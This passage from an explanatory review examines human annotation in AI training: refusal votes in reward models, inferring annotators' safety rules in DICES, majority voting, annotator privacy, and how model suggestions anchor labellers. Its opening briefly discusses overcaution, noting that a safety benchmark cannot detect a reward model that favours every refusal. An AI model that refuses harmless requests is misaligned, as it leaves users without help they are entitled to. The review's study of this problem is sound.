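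The improved reward model was still wrong more than half the time. Malik and colleagues list another reward model, built from a model of the same family and size, that scored 93.1%. The test also cannot detect excessive caution, because the right answer is always a refusal and a reward model that favoured every refusal would score 100%. The other sections test things like factual accuracy and staying on topic. Finding out whether the reversed votes had made the model too strict would require a set of harmless requests, each with a needless refusal among the answers.

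Answers that avoided sexual content also had a lower win rate, by 14 points, and this penalty did not change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal. A developer who corrects only the refusal votes would leave this one in place.

The votes also determine LMArena's public ranking of chatbots, which uses the Elo rating system from chess. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the same 1,000 votes reversed, 16 of 30 chatbots moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A 112-point lead means winning about 66% of the time. A company that wanted a high rank therefore had a reason to make its chatbot refuse less, even if the company never trained on the votes.

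### Why sustainability lost votes

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower than competing answers. Movva and colleagues doubt that this shows indifference to the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. That is weak evidence, since it counts centrists together with the left. The size of the penalty also varied with annotators' politics and country.

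The answers themselves are more informative. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user, a beginner, asked for help building a website, and the answer told them to consider the environmental impact of web hosting. Even an annotator who cared a great deal about the climate might have preferred an answer that addressed the request more directly.

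The regression cannot separate these explanations. The 34-point figure comes from a formula containing only this feature and length, so it includes any penalty for straying from the request. In the same dataset, direct, practical answers had a win rate 36 points higher, the largest advantage of any feature. The developers probably made the explanations harder to separate by telling a model to express diverse values, because such a model will sometimes bring up the environment when nobody asked about it. Annotators also differed. If their preferences follow a bell curve, as Movva and colleagues assume, about one in ten favoured the sustainable answers.

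What a developer should do next depends on the annotators' motive. If they disliked environmental advice only when it was irrelevant, the developer needs more requests where sustainability is relevant, so that the reward model can learn the difference. If they disliked it even when it was relevant, new requests would produce the same votes, and the developer would have to decide whether to follow them. Without either step, a reward model may give lower scores to answers that mention sustainability, even when a user asks how to insulate a house.

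Asking annotators for their reasons only partly reveals what affects their ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants, who had rated answers from 1 to 100 and said how much qualities such as factuality and helpfulness had influenced their choices. Ratings were 5.56 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length and 2.14 points lower for each standard deviation increase in refusal language. The survey had asked about neither. Participants' stated reasons were closely associated with how well they thought an answer did on the named quality (a standardised association of 0.55), but were almost unrelated to the answer's length (0.045). Someone who says they chose an answer because it was informative may sincerely have found it so, partly because it was long.

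The reasons were also nearly unrelated to the researchers' text measures of the named qualities, but those measures were crude. For example, the researchers measured factual content by counting numbers and capitalised words, and this count was hardly related to which answers participants considered factual.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when they rated answers in other conversations, but participants' general priorities did not predict how much weight they gave it. Annotators may therefore report more reliably on concrete questions, such as whether an answer was too long or off topic, than on why they liked it.

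Another approach is to let people correct the inference. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, point out that a student who picks Brown University over Penn State probably didn't choose it because Brown comes first in the alphabet, but a standard preference model cannot rule this out. They had a language model list plausible reasons for choices in a given field, and used the list to limit what a preference model could infer. After each choice, the program showed some participants what it had inferred about their preferences and asked them to confirm or remove each statement. For moral dilemmas, these corrections improved predictions of participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points. For films, the corrections did not improve predictions, but participants still preferred the profile that included them.

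## DICES safety ratings: inferring each annotator's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fit a small model, which they call an Annotator Policy Model, to each annotator's labels and read from it the rules that the person seems to follow. This lets a developer see which preferences each annotator seems to hold, which a description of a whole dataset, like the one Movva and colleagues produced for LMArena, doesn't show.

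Researchers have tried inferring each annotator's rules from the ratings in DICES, a public collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A large panel of raters judged the conversations for safety and often disagreed. The remedy depends on the reason for the disagreement, which the label "unsafe" doesn't reveal. If a rater misunderstands the task, the instructions need to be clearer. If the safety policy doesn't cover a case, the developer should rewrite the policy. If raters hold different values, someone has to decide whose values the chatbot will follow.

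### Why the researchers do not ask for reasons

Asking annotators to write down their reasons takes time on every item, and free text from different people is hard to compare. Oesterling and colleagues also doubt that the reasons would be accurate. They cite *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), in which Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explaining their own behaviour often name a cause that seems plausible instead of recalling what they thought. In one experiment Nisbett and Wilson describe, people wrote essays against their own opinions and moved towards the position they had defended. Afterwards they said they had already held the new opinion a week earlier.

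Prejudice gives people another reason to misreport how they made a decision. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) ran six studies of hiring and college admissions in which race or gender swayed participants' choices. Participants justified these choices by inflating the importance of the qualifications their preferred candidate had, and so appeared unbiased even to themselves. A labeller who rejects qualified applicants from the North district might sincerely blame the applicants' references.

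Stated reasons can still be informative. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between these reports and weights inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared stated and inferred weights for parents choosing schools, and found that the two implied different choices in 18% of cases.

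These results fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory better than they first appear to, because the theory predicts accurate reports when an influence is easy to notice and a plausible cause. The size of a home is both. Annotators can probably say whether an insult led them to rate a reply unsafe, but their reports about the effect of a speaker's dialect are less reliable.

### From labels to rules

Oesterling and colleagues begin with a list of concepts that a text may contain. For BeaverTails, a public collection of chatbot responses, they had GPT-4o pick out every word or phrase relevant to safety. They then removed near-duplicates and grouped related terms, such as "bullets" and "gunpowder" under "ammunition", leaving 483 concepts. An embedding model marked the concepts in each response, about ten per response on average. Every annotator's model uses the same marks, so the models can differ only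 in how the labels depend on the concepts.

The researchers fit two kinds of model to each annotator's labels. One is a weighted sum:

P(unsafe) = σ(b + w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …)

Here σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model, c₁ is 1 if the first concept is present and 0 otherwise, w₁ is that concept's weight, and b sets the score when no concepts are present. In the model of GPT-4o's own labels, "weaponry" has a weight of 1.33, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by almost four. The other kind of model is a list of rules, and it labels a response "unsafe" if the response matches any one of them. GPT-4o's list includes a rule for weaponry, one for explosives, and one for substances and harm together.

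No weight can be negative, and no rule can make a text safer. Oesterling and colleagues reason that people call a text unsafe because of what it contains, whereas a rule like "safe if it mentions food" would probably reflect a coincidence. But this restriction makes some allowances for context hard to represent. Sap and colleagues' annotators found some tweets less offensive once they knew that the writer was probably Black. A model of this kind could represent that only if its list had a separate concept for the same word used by an outsider.

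To compare two annotators, a program removes the concepts or rules that their models share and displays the rest.

### Tests on AI annotators

The researchers first tested the method on labels that five language models gave to BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons and to a second collection, WildGuardMix. They also fitted models to the labels supplied with each collection.

| Labels to predict | Accuracy of weighted sum | Accuracy of rules | Share of "unsafe" labels the rules caught |
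|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, five AI annotators | 73–82% | 71–83% | 47–78% |
| BeaverTails, supplied labels | 90% | 91% | 88% |
| WildGuardMix, five AI annotators | 74–79% | 76–80% | 48–62% |
| WildGuardMix, supplied labels | 76% | 77% | 62% |

According to the paper's summary, the models that imitate AI annotators are more than 80% accurate, but only five of the 20 results for AI annotators are above 80%. Any two AI annotators disagreed on 10 to 20% of BeaverTails responses, while the models built to imitate a single annotator mispredicted that annotator's labels on 17 to 29%. Another annotator's labels could therefore predict an annotator's labels as well as the model built to imitate them, and a difference between two such models may come from fitting error rather than a difference between the annotators.

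The method did find differences that the researchers had planted. They told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe when labelling as "Alice" and drugs as safe when labelling as "Bob". The concepts used only by Alice's model all concerned drugs, and those used only by Bob's all concerned weapons. This was an easy test because Alice and Bob disagreed about whole subjects, and the list had many concepts for each subject. Real annotators may differ over a tone of voice or a single word.

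A model can also predict labels from something that only accompanies the annotator's real reason. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the concepts behind the model's prediction from texts that an annotator had called unsafe. If the annotator relied on the same concepts, the annotator's label should change too. The model and the annotator agreed on most of the edited texts.

That is weaker support than it seems, because some edits removed far more than one concept. One turned advice on posting a bomb into advice on posting a gift, which almost any annotator would accept. Edits guided by a different annotator's rules would have made a useful comparison. In another case, the editor left instructions for a petrol bomb intact but added a note calling them fictional, and GPT-4o, as the annotator, changed its label to "safe".

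### Three disagreements in DICES

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations. Each person answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. An in-house safety expert also gave every conversation a "gold" label, which a pool of five experts verified.

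Oesterling and colleagues wrote a new list of 54 concepts for DICES, including some about behaviour, such as "model: changing the subject". A small language model marked which concepts applied to each conversation. The researchers then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the gold labels.

Some raters called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot replied safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a misunderstanding, because the raters were supposed to judge only the reply. The raters may not have been careless, though, because Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as checking what "the conversation" contains, even though the screen highlighted the chatbot's last reply.

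Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The gold labels mark such replies as safe, but the policy didn't specify whether changing the subject was enough. Oesterling and colleagues accept that these raters' objection was reasonable.

The researchers looked for differences between demographic groups by fitting a model to the majority label within each group. In one conversation, the user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded warmly about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennials judged this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Only the Millennials' model had a rule that flagged a false claim presented as true when the chatbot was kind and changed the subject.

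The Millennials' complaint is much the same as one that was classed as policy ambiguity when individual raters made it. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity and differing values are hard to separate, and that their models show what annotators disagree about but not why.

They also checked whether a group's distinctive rules explain its distinctive labels. Among the conversations that group A labeled unsafe and group B labeled safe, they calculated the share flagged by a rule found only in A's model and by none of the shared rules. They report that the distinctive rules tended to apply to these conversations, although less for white raters. But the calculation covers the whole dataset, including the conversations used to fit the rules, so a rule tailored to one odd conversation would count as a success.

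A group's rule is a poor guide to how its individual members rate. *AltRA-Test* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.20 for the whole DICES panel and between 0.14 and 0.25 within 13 demographic groups. People of the same age, sex, race or education agreed with one another about as little as the whole panel did. Oesterling and colleagues also warn against using their group findings to predict what an individual will think.

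### What majority voting erases

Developers usually combine labels by majority vote. In DICES, all 29 Black raters could call a conversation unsafe and it would still be labelled safe unless at least 33 of the other 94 raters also called it unsafe. The training data would then contain only the "safe" label, with no record of the 29 objections.

Oesterling and colleagues compared each group's rules with rules fitted to the overall majority vote. For most groups, some rules identified conversations that the group considered unsafe but the majority considered safe. The rules captured less of the disagreement for women, white raters, Gen Z and people with degrees. The researchers suggest that these groups' views were closer to the majority's because they were the largest in their categories. That is plausible for Gen Z, which had 56 raters, but size can't explain much of the result for women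 or white raters, because the panel had 62 women and 61 men, and 30 white raters and 29 Black raters.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, concludes that majority voting typically favours a Western, white and male perspective. Judging from DICES, the sex that majority voting favours may depend on the panel.

The effect also varies by task. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021) measured each annotator's agreement with the majority label (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). When labeling texts for disgust, 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a separate dataset labeled for positive and negative sentiment, white annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. This gap was statistically significant, but individuals typically differed from their own group's average by about five times as much. Majority voting therefore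 overruled many annotators whose race would not have predicted their views.

Keeping the minority's labels doesn't ensure that a model will reflect them. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) used about 20,000 posts, each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal by three crowd workers. They trained one classifier on the majority labels, another on the proportion of votes for each label, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators. On disputed posts, all three classifiers matched the majority label about 70% of the time. The third averaged its outputs to choose a label, which may have merged the views it had learned separately.

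Oesterling and colleagues propose adding the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to the majority's rules, so that a conversation is flagged if any group's rule applies. This would protect people who see a harm that others miss. But rules in these models can only make a text less safe, so the combined list would also preserve any prejudice in a group's rules. If one group's rule flagged harmless posts in African American English, no other group's rule could cancel it. Oversampling dissent has a similar problem because, as *AltRA-Test* points out, diverse labels alone are not enough to distinguish a minority's view from noise.

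### What the rules can miss

An inferred rule can mention only concepts on the list. The 54 concepts for DICES include "hate speech or slurs" and "target: a protected group", but none covers the speaker's dialect. A rater who judged African American English more harshly might therefore seem to have a strict rule about slurs, and a developer would miss the bias.

Oesterling and colleagues want the concepts to be plain facts about a text, so that only the annotators' interpretations differ. But some concepts, such as "model: kind and empathetic", are themselves judgments, and the language model that marks them can be wrong. One rule, found only among college-educated raters, required both coordinated misinformation and a chatbot that refused to answer. The paper's example is a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. The rule separated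 the two groups' labels in this case, but it hardly describes what the raters objected to.

The ratings also vary in quality. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters from their analysis, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Oesterling and colleagues used all 123, so some of the inferred rules may describe raters who barely read the conversations.

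The gold labels are not an independent standard either, because the experts who supplied them also write the guidelines for raters. Comparing a rater's labels with theirs therefore shows where the rater departs from company policy. The gold label and the majority vote differed on 34% of conversations. In 30% only the expert saw a danger, and in 4% only the majority did. Yet the examples of a misunderstanding and an ambiguous policy both involve raters who were stricter than the expert. To study the more common disagreement, where only the expert sees a danger, a developer would look for rules in the gold model that the raters' models lack.

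Oesterling and colleagues leave to later work the question of whether acting on the inferred rules would make annotators agree more or change a model's behaviour. They did not rewrite the policy, collect new labels or retrain a chatbot.

### A profile of every rater

A model of one person's labels is also a profile of that person. About 22% of the DICES conversations concern race and 14% politics, so a list of what someone flags may suggest opinions they never stated. An employer could use such a list, which might be wrong, to drop annotators whose views it disliked.

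DICES identifies its raters by number, not name, and they could decline to answer any demographic question. Their consent form lets Google share de-identified data "for any purpose and without limitation", which is broad enough to cover inferring their rules. But the dataset also gives each rater's age group, sex and race. These categories form 30 combinations, with an average of about four raters in each. Someone who knew that a colleague had taken part could use them to narrow the possible matches to a few profiles.

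*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual medical labels under random identifiers usually carries little risk, because most of the annotators are professionals who have consented and identifying them would take considerable effort. The argument is less convincing for safety ratings, which may reveal more about an annotator's politics than a doctor's reading of a scan does.

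Asking annotators for written reasons would make them easier to recognise. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a program to tell which of four annotators had produced a label and its written explanation. It was right 57% of the time from one example and 96% from a group of 50. Picking one person out of thousands would be harder, but the result shows that an annotator's consistent personal style is still detectable when their name is removed.

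Developers can reduce the privacy risk by collecting less information about annotators. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicts ratings without linking each person's answers. It finds that questions about online preferences are a useful, less invasive substitute for extensive demographic questions. Adding more annotators may also help, but *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which modelled 5,002 annotators, notes that this improves privacy only if developers combine the individual predictions effectively.

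A developer may not need to keep the profiles. Individual rules can reveal a confusing instruction, but the developer can delete them once the instruction is fixed. For correcting the chatbot itself, Ferrara and colleagues found that one shared estimate of bias worked nearly as well as 60 personal ones.

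## Explanations shown to people while they label

The rules that researchers inferred from DICES help developers understand how annotators label, but developers can also show annotators explanations of the model they are helping to train. An annotator who sees that an admissions model counts the North district against an applicant might object. But the annotator also sees the model's answer, and people tend to shift their own answers towards one they have already seen, an effect called anchoring.

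### A program that chooses the questions

In active learning, a program chooses which items people label, so that the model needs fewer labels. It usually picks the item the current model is least certain about. For a yes/no question, that is the item with a predicted probability closest to 50%. After an annotator labels the item, the program retrains the model and picks another. The annotator sees only the questions during this process.

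Explainable active learning also shows annotators the model's predicted label and the reasons for it. In each round of the loop described in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (2020), the program selects an item, predicts its label, and highlights the features most responsible for the prediction before the annotator labels it. Over many rounds, the annotator can follow what the model is learning.

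This way of choosing items can hide bias. If the college's model confidently rejects everyone from the North district, the program will seldom show the labeller those applicants, so the labeller will have few chances to see the reason or correct it.

### Guessing incomes from census records

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) showed labellers explanations from a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each profile came from an American census survey and listed eight attributes, including occupation, marital status, race and gender. The model was a weighted sum, so its weights directly showed how each attribute affected the prediction. A bar chart displayed the five attributes that counted most, along with the model's baseline, set on the assumption that most people earn less.

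The analysis covered 36 crowd workers, 12 in each of three groups. The first group saw only the profile and gave a label. The second also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was correct. The third saw the prediction and the bar chart, and also rated the model's reasoning. Everyone first practised on 20 profiles with the answers revealed, and could consult a document giving the share of high earners for each attribute value.

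Each person then answered 20 questions from an early-stage model and 20 from a late-stage one, in random order. The early model had learned from two labelled profiles and was 50–55% accurate. The late model had learned from 200 more, all correctly labelled, and was about 80% accurate. The program retrained the model after every answer.

| Model and display | Labels that agreed with the model | Labels that were right | Model's accuracy afterwards |
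|---|---|---|---|
| Early, profile only | 55.0% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| Early, prediction | 58.3% | 62.1% | 64.2% |
| Early, prediction and reasons | 62.9% | 63.3% | 64.0% |
| Late, profile only | 47.9% | 54.2% | 80.4% |
| Late, prediction | 55.8% | 58.8% | 80.8% |
| Late, prediction and reasons | 60.0% | 55.0% | 80.3% |

People who saw the model's prediction and reasons agreed with it more often than people who saw neither, by 8 percentage points early on and 12 later. This difference was statistically significant, but the difference between people who saw the prediction alone and people who saw it with reasons was not. The experiment therefore shows that predictions and reasons together anchor people, but not how much the reasons add.

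The anchoring did no measurable harm, as neither the annotators' accuracy nor the model's improvement differed reliably between groups. But with 12 people per group, only a large difference would have been detectable, and two altered labels among the late model's 222 could hardly have changed its accuracy. Ghai and colleagues also did not break down the errors by sex or race, so they could have missed a shift that hurt one sex or race and helped another.

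Explanations did make people warier of the poor early model. On a five-point scale of trust in the model for real use, the group that saw explanations rated the early model 2.42 and the late one 2.99. The group that saw only profiles rated them 3.14 and 3.00, so it did not notice the difference in quality. Seeing the prediction alone did not help either. That group's ratings were 2.80 and 2.71 in the January 2020 preprint, but the published version changes the early model's rating to 3.83.

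The two versions also conflict on mental workload. The preprint reports that the work was less demanding when people saw the prediction and reasons, while the published version reports that it was more demanding, so the experiment is poor evidence about workload. People who saw reasons were less satisfied with the task, perhaps because they could see how slowly the model learned.

### Sponsored posts

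In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) gave annotators explanations written by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Eleven volunteers, four of them legal experts in social media advertising, judged from the captions whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Seven people labelled without explanations and eight with them; four people did both. A typical explanation listed key phrases, such as a brand's handle, and added that a discount code suggested a partnership. It did not state whether GPT-3.5 had judged the post to be sponsored, though a reader could often guess.

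When annotators saw explanations, they all agreed on about 54% of posts, up from about 46% without them, and Krippendorff's alpha rose by 16%. Agreement between the majority and GPT rose from 85.5% to 90.5%. Among the legal experts it rose from 77.5% to 92%, but each figure comes from only two people, and the pairs differed.

Annotators with explanations also labelled 59.8% of posts as sponsored, compared with 54.6% without them. In most subgroups, this share and the agreement with GPT rose roughly in proportion, which Bertaglia and colleagues interpret as no clear bias towards GPT's predictions. But they had instructed GPT to favour "sponsored" when in doubt, to catch hidden advertisements. Annotators who copied GPT would therefore raise both figures together.

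On an earlier set of 1,283 posts, GPT found 89% of the undisclosed advertisements but, judging by its published scores, also flagged nearly half of the posts that annotators considered unsponsored. Some of the extra "sponsored" labels may therefore have been GPT's false alarms.

The clearest sign of copying comes from the four people who labelled in both conditions. Their majority label matched GPT's on 78.5% of posts at first and 87% later (17 more posts), while the share of posts they called sponsored hardly changed. Seeing the same posts twice may have contributed to the rise in agreement.

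The study checked labels against known answers only for about 30 posts with an open disclosure such as "#ad". Accuracy on these rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, a difference of about one post. Every post in the set was an advertisement, so someone who labelled everything "sponsored" would have scored 100%. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that annotators who agree "could be wrongly applying a consistent judgement".

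### Faces seen through a model's mistakes

*A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019) looked at what happens when an explanation is helpful but the model is wrong. In the study, 62 crowd workers saw photographs of angry and happy faces with only some of the pixels visible. These were the pixels that one of three explanation methods had ranked as most important to a model's prediction. Each face appeared ten times, with the visible share growing from 5% to 60%. Workers could answer "angry", "happy" or "I don't know".

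When about 15% of the pixels were visible, workers identified more emotions correctly with a method called guided backpropagation than with either of the other two. The model was right only about 59% of the time, and when it was wrong, workers using guided backpropagation also tended to give the model's wrong answer more often.

Biessmann and Refiano report this as a trend, without a significance test, and they used only ten faces. A less worrying explanation is that guided backpropagation led people to answer more often. When few pixels were visible, it prompted nearly twice as many answers as the weakest method, and people who say "I don't know" less often will make more mistakes of every kind.

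The workers never saw the model's answer, so they could not have copied it. But if a model mistakes a grimace for a smile because of the corners of the mouth, a person who sees little else may make the same mistake for the same reason. In both this study and the one on sponsored posts, people seem to have moved towards the model's answer even though they were not shown it.

### Suggestions from language models

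More recent experiments are larger but show people suggested labels without reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations. Their main test used 200 excerpts from New York about Covid-19, with 20 possible labels, such as mistrust of vaccines. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some workers labelled unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

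Without suggestions, a majority of annotators applied 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. With suggestions, a majority applied 81–87%, depending on how the screen displayed the suggestions. The share that all five annotators applied rose from 8% to as much as 38%. Annotators felt more confident but worked no faster, perhaps partly because they also had to answer a question about the suggestions.

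The change affected what a reader would conclude about the community from the dataset. Unaided annotators found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data. Annotators who saw suggestions found 19, which made the rarest personal motive one of the most common. The suggestions could have drawn attention to cases that the unaided annotators missed, but the study has no independent standard for checking this.

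People are least likely to catch the errors that take the most thought to spot. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures taken from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% when spotting the error required understanding the rules for what counted.

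A prejudiced suggestion would probably resemble that last kind of error. "Reject" is an ordinary label for an applicant, so a reviewer would have to compare many applications to see what was wrong with it.

### How the new labels confirm the old bias

Suppose the college trains a model on its old decisions and then hires new annotators who do not share the labeller's prejudice. Only members of group B live in the North district. Without the model, each annotator would accept 70% of the qualified applicants from North and reject the other 30% through independent mistakes. The model rejects every qualified applicant from North, and the explanation shown is their address. The annotators sometimes follow the model, and the college retrains it on their labels.

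If an annotator copies the model on a share f of items and agrees with it at the unaided rate a on the rest, overall agreement rises from a to f + (1 − f)a. Under this simple assumption, the results for people who saw predictions and reasons in Ghai and colleagues' experiment imply an f of about 18% with the early model and 23% with the late one.

The table shows outcomes for the North district's qualified applicants at different rates of copying. The last column assumes that the model outputs only yes or no and that nothing else in the files distinguishes these applicants.

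| Share of answers copied | Labels that accept | Two annotators agree | Majority of five accepts | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 58% | 84% | Accepts all |
| 20% | 56% | 51% | 61% | Accepts all |
| 80% | 14% | 76% | 2% | Rejects all |

If annotators copied the model's answers at the rate seen in the income experiment, their new labels would still break the loop. Once they copy more than about 29% of the answers, most labels become rejections and the bias survives retraining. The rate of copying varies with the task, and the large shifts in Schroeder and colleagues' study suggest that it can be well above 29% when the categories are open to interpretation.

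Agreement between annotators is a poor way to tell which of these situations a developer is in. It rises from 58% to 76% as the share of correct labels falls from 70% to 14%. Annotators who follow the same model make the same mistakes. This shared bias raises agreement, and a majority vote does not remove it. Beck and colleagues therefore caution that agreement may overstate quality when all annotators have seen the same suggestions.

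The model's test score can mislead in the same way. In the table's last row, the old model rejects every qualified applicant from the district and matches 98% of the majority's new labels, up from 16% when the annotators worked alone. Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect with F1, a score that penalises both missed and wrongly applied labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In a similar comparison, Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had changed.

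None of these experiments followed a prejudice against a group through the whole loop. Ghai and colleagues retrained their model but did not test it for bias, and Schroeder and colleagues did not retrain a model. The evidence supports the individual steps, but the claim that they combine to preserve a social bias rests on arithmetic like that in the table.

### What annotators notice when they see reasons

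Explanations also prompt people to express knowledge that a label cannot record. In the income experiment, people who saw only the prediction mostly wrote about the attributes they had relied on. Of the 12 who saw the reasons for it, nine commented on the model's attributes or weights. One was "not sure why females would be rated negatively", and another asked why divorce counted in someone's favour. Others wanted the model to combine attributes, for instance by ignoring education above a certain age.

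The comment about women shows an annotator noticing a possible bias while labelling. It had no effect on the model, because the program learned only from the labels. Not everyone would have agreed that the weight was a mistake. The task was to predict what people really earned, and annotators had a document giving the share of high earners of each sex. If fewer women earned over $80,000, a negative weight could make the predictions more accurate, but a company deciding whom to offer a service might still find it unacceptable.

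People also rated the reasons higher when the model's prediction was right than when it was wrong. When people rejected a prediction, they tended to rate the reasons higher if the rejection was a mistake, although this result was not statistically significant. A developer could use such ratings to give doubtful corrections less weight. Other systems let people edit the explanation itself.

The other argument for explanations is that they expose a poor model. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, in *No Explainability without Accountability*, had people review a program that sorted emails into "hockey" and "baseball". When the program was right about three-quarters of the time, highlighting the three words behind each decision lowered trust and increased frustration. Letting people give corrections had the opposite effects, so they were especially unhappy when they could see the program's faults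 but do nothing about them.

However, people's trust in a system does not always follow its quality. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) found that people who corrected the boxes a system drew around objects in photographs trusted it less than people who did not. There was no such loss of trust among people who adjusted a list of words describing a paragraph's topic, which is more a matter of opinion. Participants in the word task also thought the system was becoming more accurate when its accuracy had not changed. Judging whether a comment is toxic is closer to the word task, so annotators might believe that a biased moderation model is learning from them when it is not.

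People who distrust a model may still let it influence their labels. Of the three groups that worked with Ghai and colleagues' early model, the one that saw explanations trusted it least and agreed with it most. Rating whether a model is fit for use is a different judgement from deciding whether a particular person earned $80,000, and on a hard case people may find even a dubious hint better than nothing.

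### Labelling before looking

Ghai and colleagues suggest asking annotators for their own judgement before showing them the explanation. They did not test this, but it follows from the evidence on anchoring. If the developer saves both the initial and final answers, the initial answer is free of the model's influence on that item, and the changes show which way the model influences people. If annotators keep changing "accept" to "reject" for one district, that pattern is worth investigating. Asking first adds a step for each item. Reviewing suggestions may save less time than developers expect, judging by Schroeder and colleagues' results.

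Their other proposal, a partial explanation that hides the model's verdict, looks less promising. Neither the explanations of sponsored posts nor the masked faces showed the verdict.

Developers who need the speed of model suggestions can still have people label a random sample without them, and use only that sample to test the model. Random selection would also bring in cases where the model is confidently wrong, which uncertainty sampling tends to skip. The sample's labels will still contain any bias the annotators share, but none added by the model's suggestions.

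The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects how people label. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong marked fewer as wrong. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Missed errors are the greater danger when annotators already tend to overlook a bias. A developer could let annotators reject a suggestion with one click and have someone else correct the item.

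In the same experiment, offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Neither did starting with three wrong suggestions, which might have been expected to make people more careful. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than enthusiasts, but they also rejected more correct figures. Crowd workers recruited without the survey performed much like the enthusiasts, so a developer who wants sceptical checkers will probably have to look for them.

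Finally, a small panel separate from the people who label the training data could review the model's explanations and raise objections like the one about women's incomes. The panel's own labels would not enter the training set.

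## Showing people a model of their own judgments

Annotators who see a model's reasons may move towards its answers. *Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (Yang, Arai and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that instead fitted a model to one person's judgments and showed that person the result.

Earlier attempts to make people fairer had often changed their opinions but not their decisions. Yang and colleagues describe a company where employees learned their scores on a test of unconscious gender bias and took a course on stereotypes. Their attitudes improved, but they chose women as mentors and top employees no more often than before. The psychologists Wilson and Brekke had argued that to correct a bias, people must know they have it, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and adjust their answers. The course gave little help with the adjustment,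 and neither would a simple reminder of the kind proposed for crowd workers.

### A student model and a teacher model

The program starts with 100 judgments by one person, such as whether each of 100 people has a high income. It fits a weighted sum of attributes, including age, occupation and race, to these judgments. The fitted sum, called the student model, is an estimate of how the person decides.

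The program then fits a teacher model to the same answers, with a penalty for treating two groups differently. The fairness rule is demographic parity:

P(favourable answer | group 1) = P(favourable answer | group 2)

The teacher model stays as close as possible to the person's own judgments while evening out the rates. Its training does not use the correct answers.

To choose examples for the person to study, the program calculates how each one would change the student model. Let w be the student's weights and w* the teacher's. If the student learned from a profile x with the corrected answer y, its weights would become w − η∇L(x, y), where L is the error on that example and η is the step size. The program picks the examples that would bring the student's weights closest to w*.

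The person sees five examples at a time, each with the answer they gave and the one they should have given "to be fair". In one example, a participant had guessed that a self-employed man from the Philippines with a professional degree had a low income, and the advice was to answer "high". Below are two coloured copies of the profile, one showing which attributes push the person's answers up or down and the other showing the same for the teacher model.

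### Ninety-nine participants

Yang and colleagues recruited 459 workers from Lancers, a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Most played a landlord who had to guess which American tenants were in the top fifth of earners while being fair to white and non-white people. The others played a credit examiner who had to predict which borrowers would fail to repay while being fair to men and women. Each profile included a photograph of a face.

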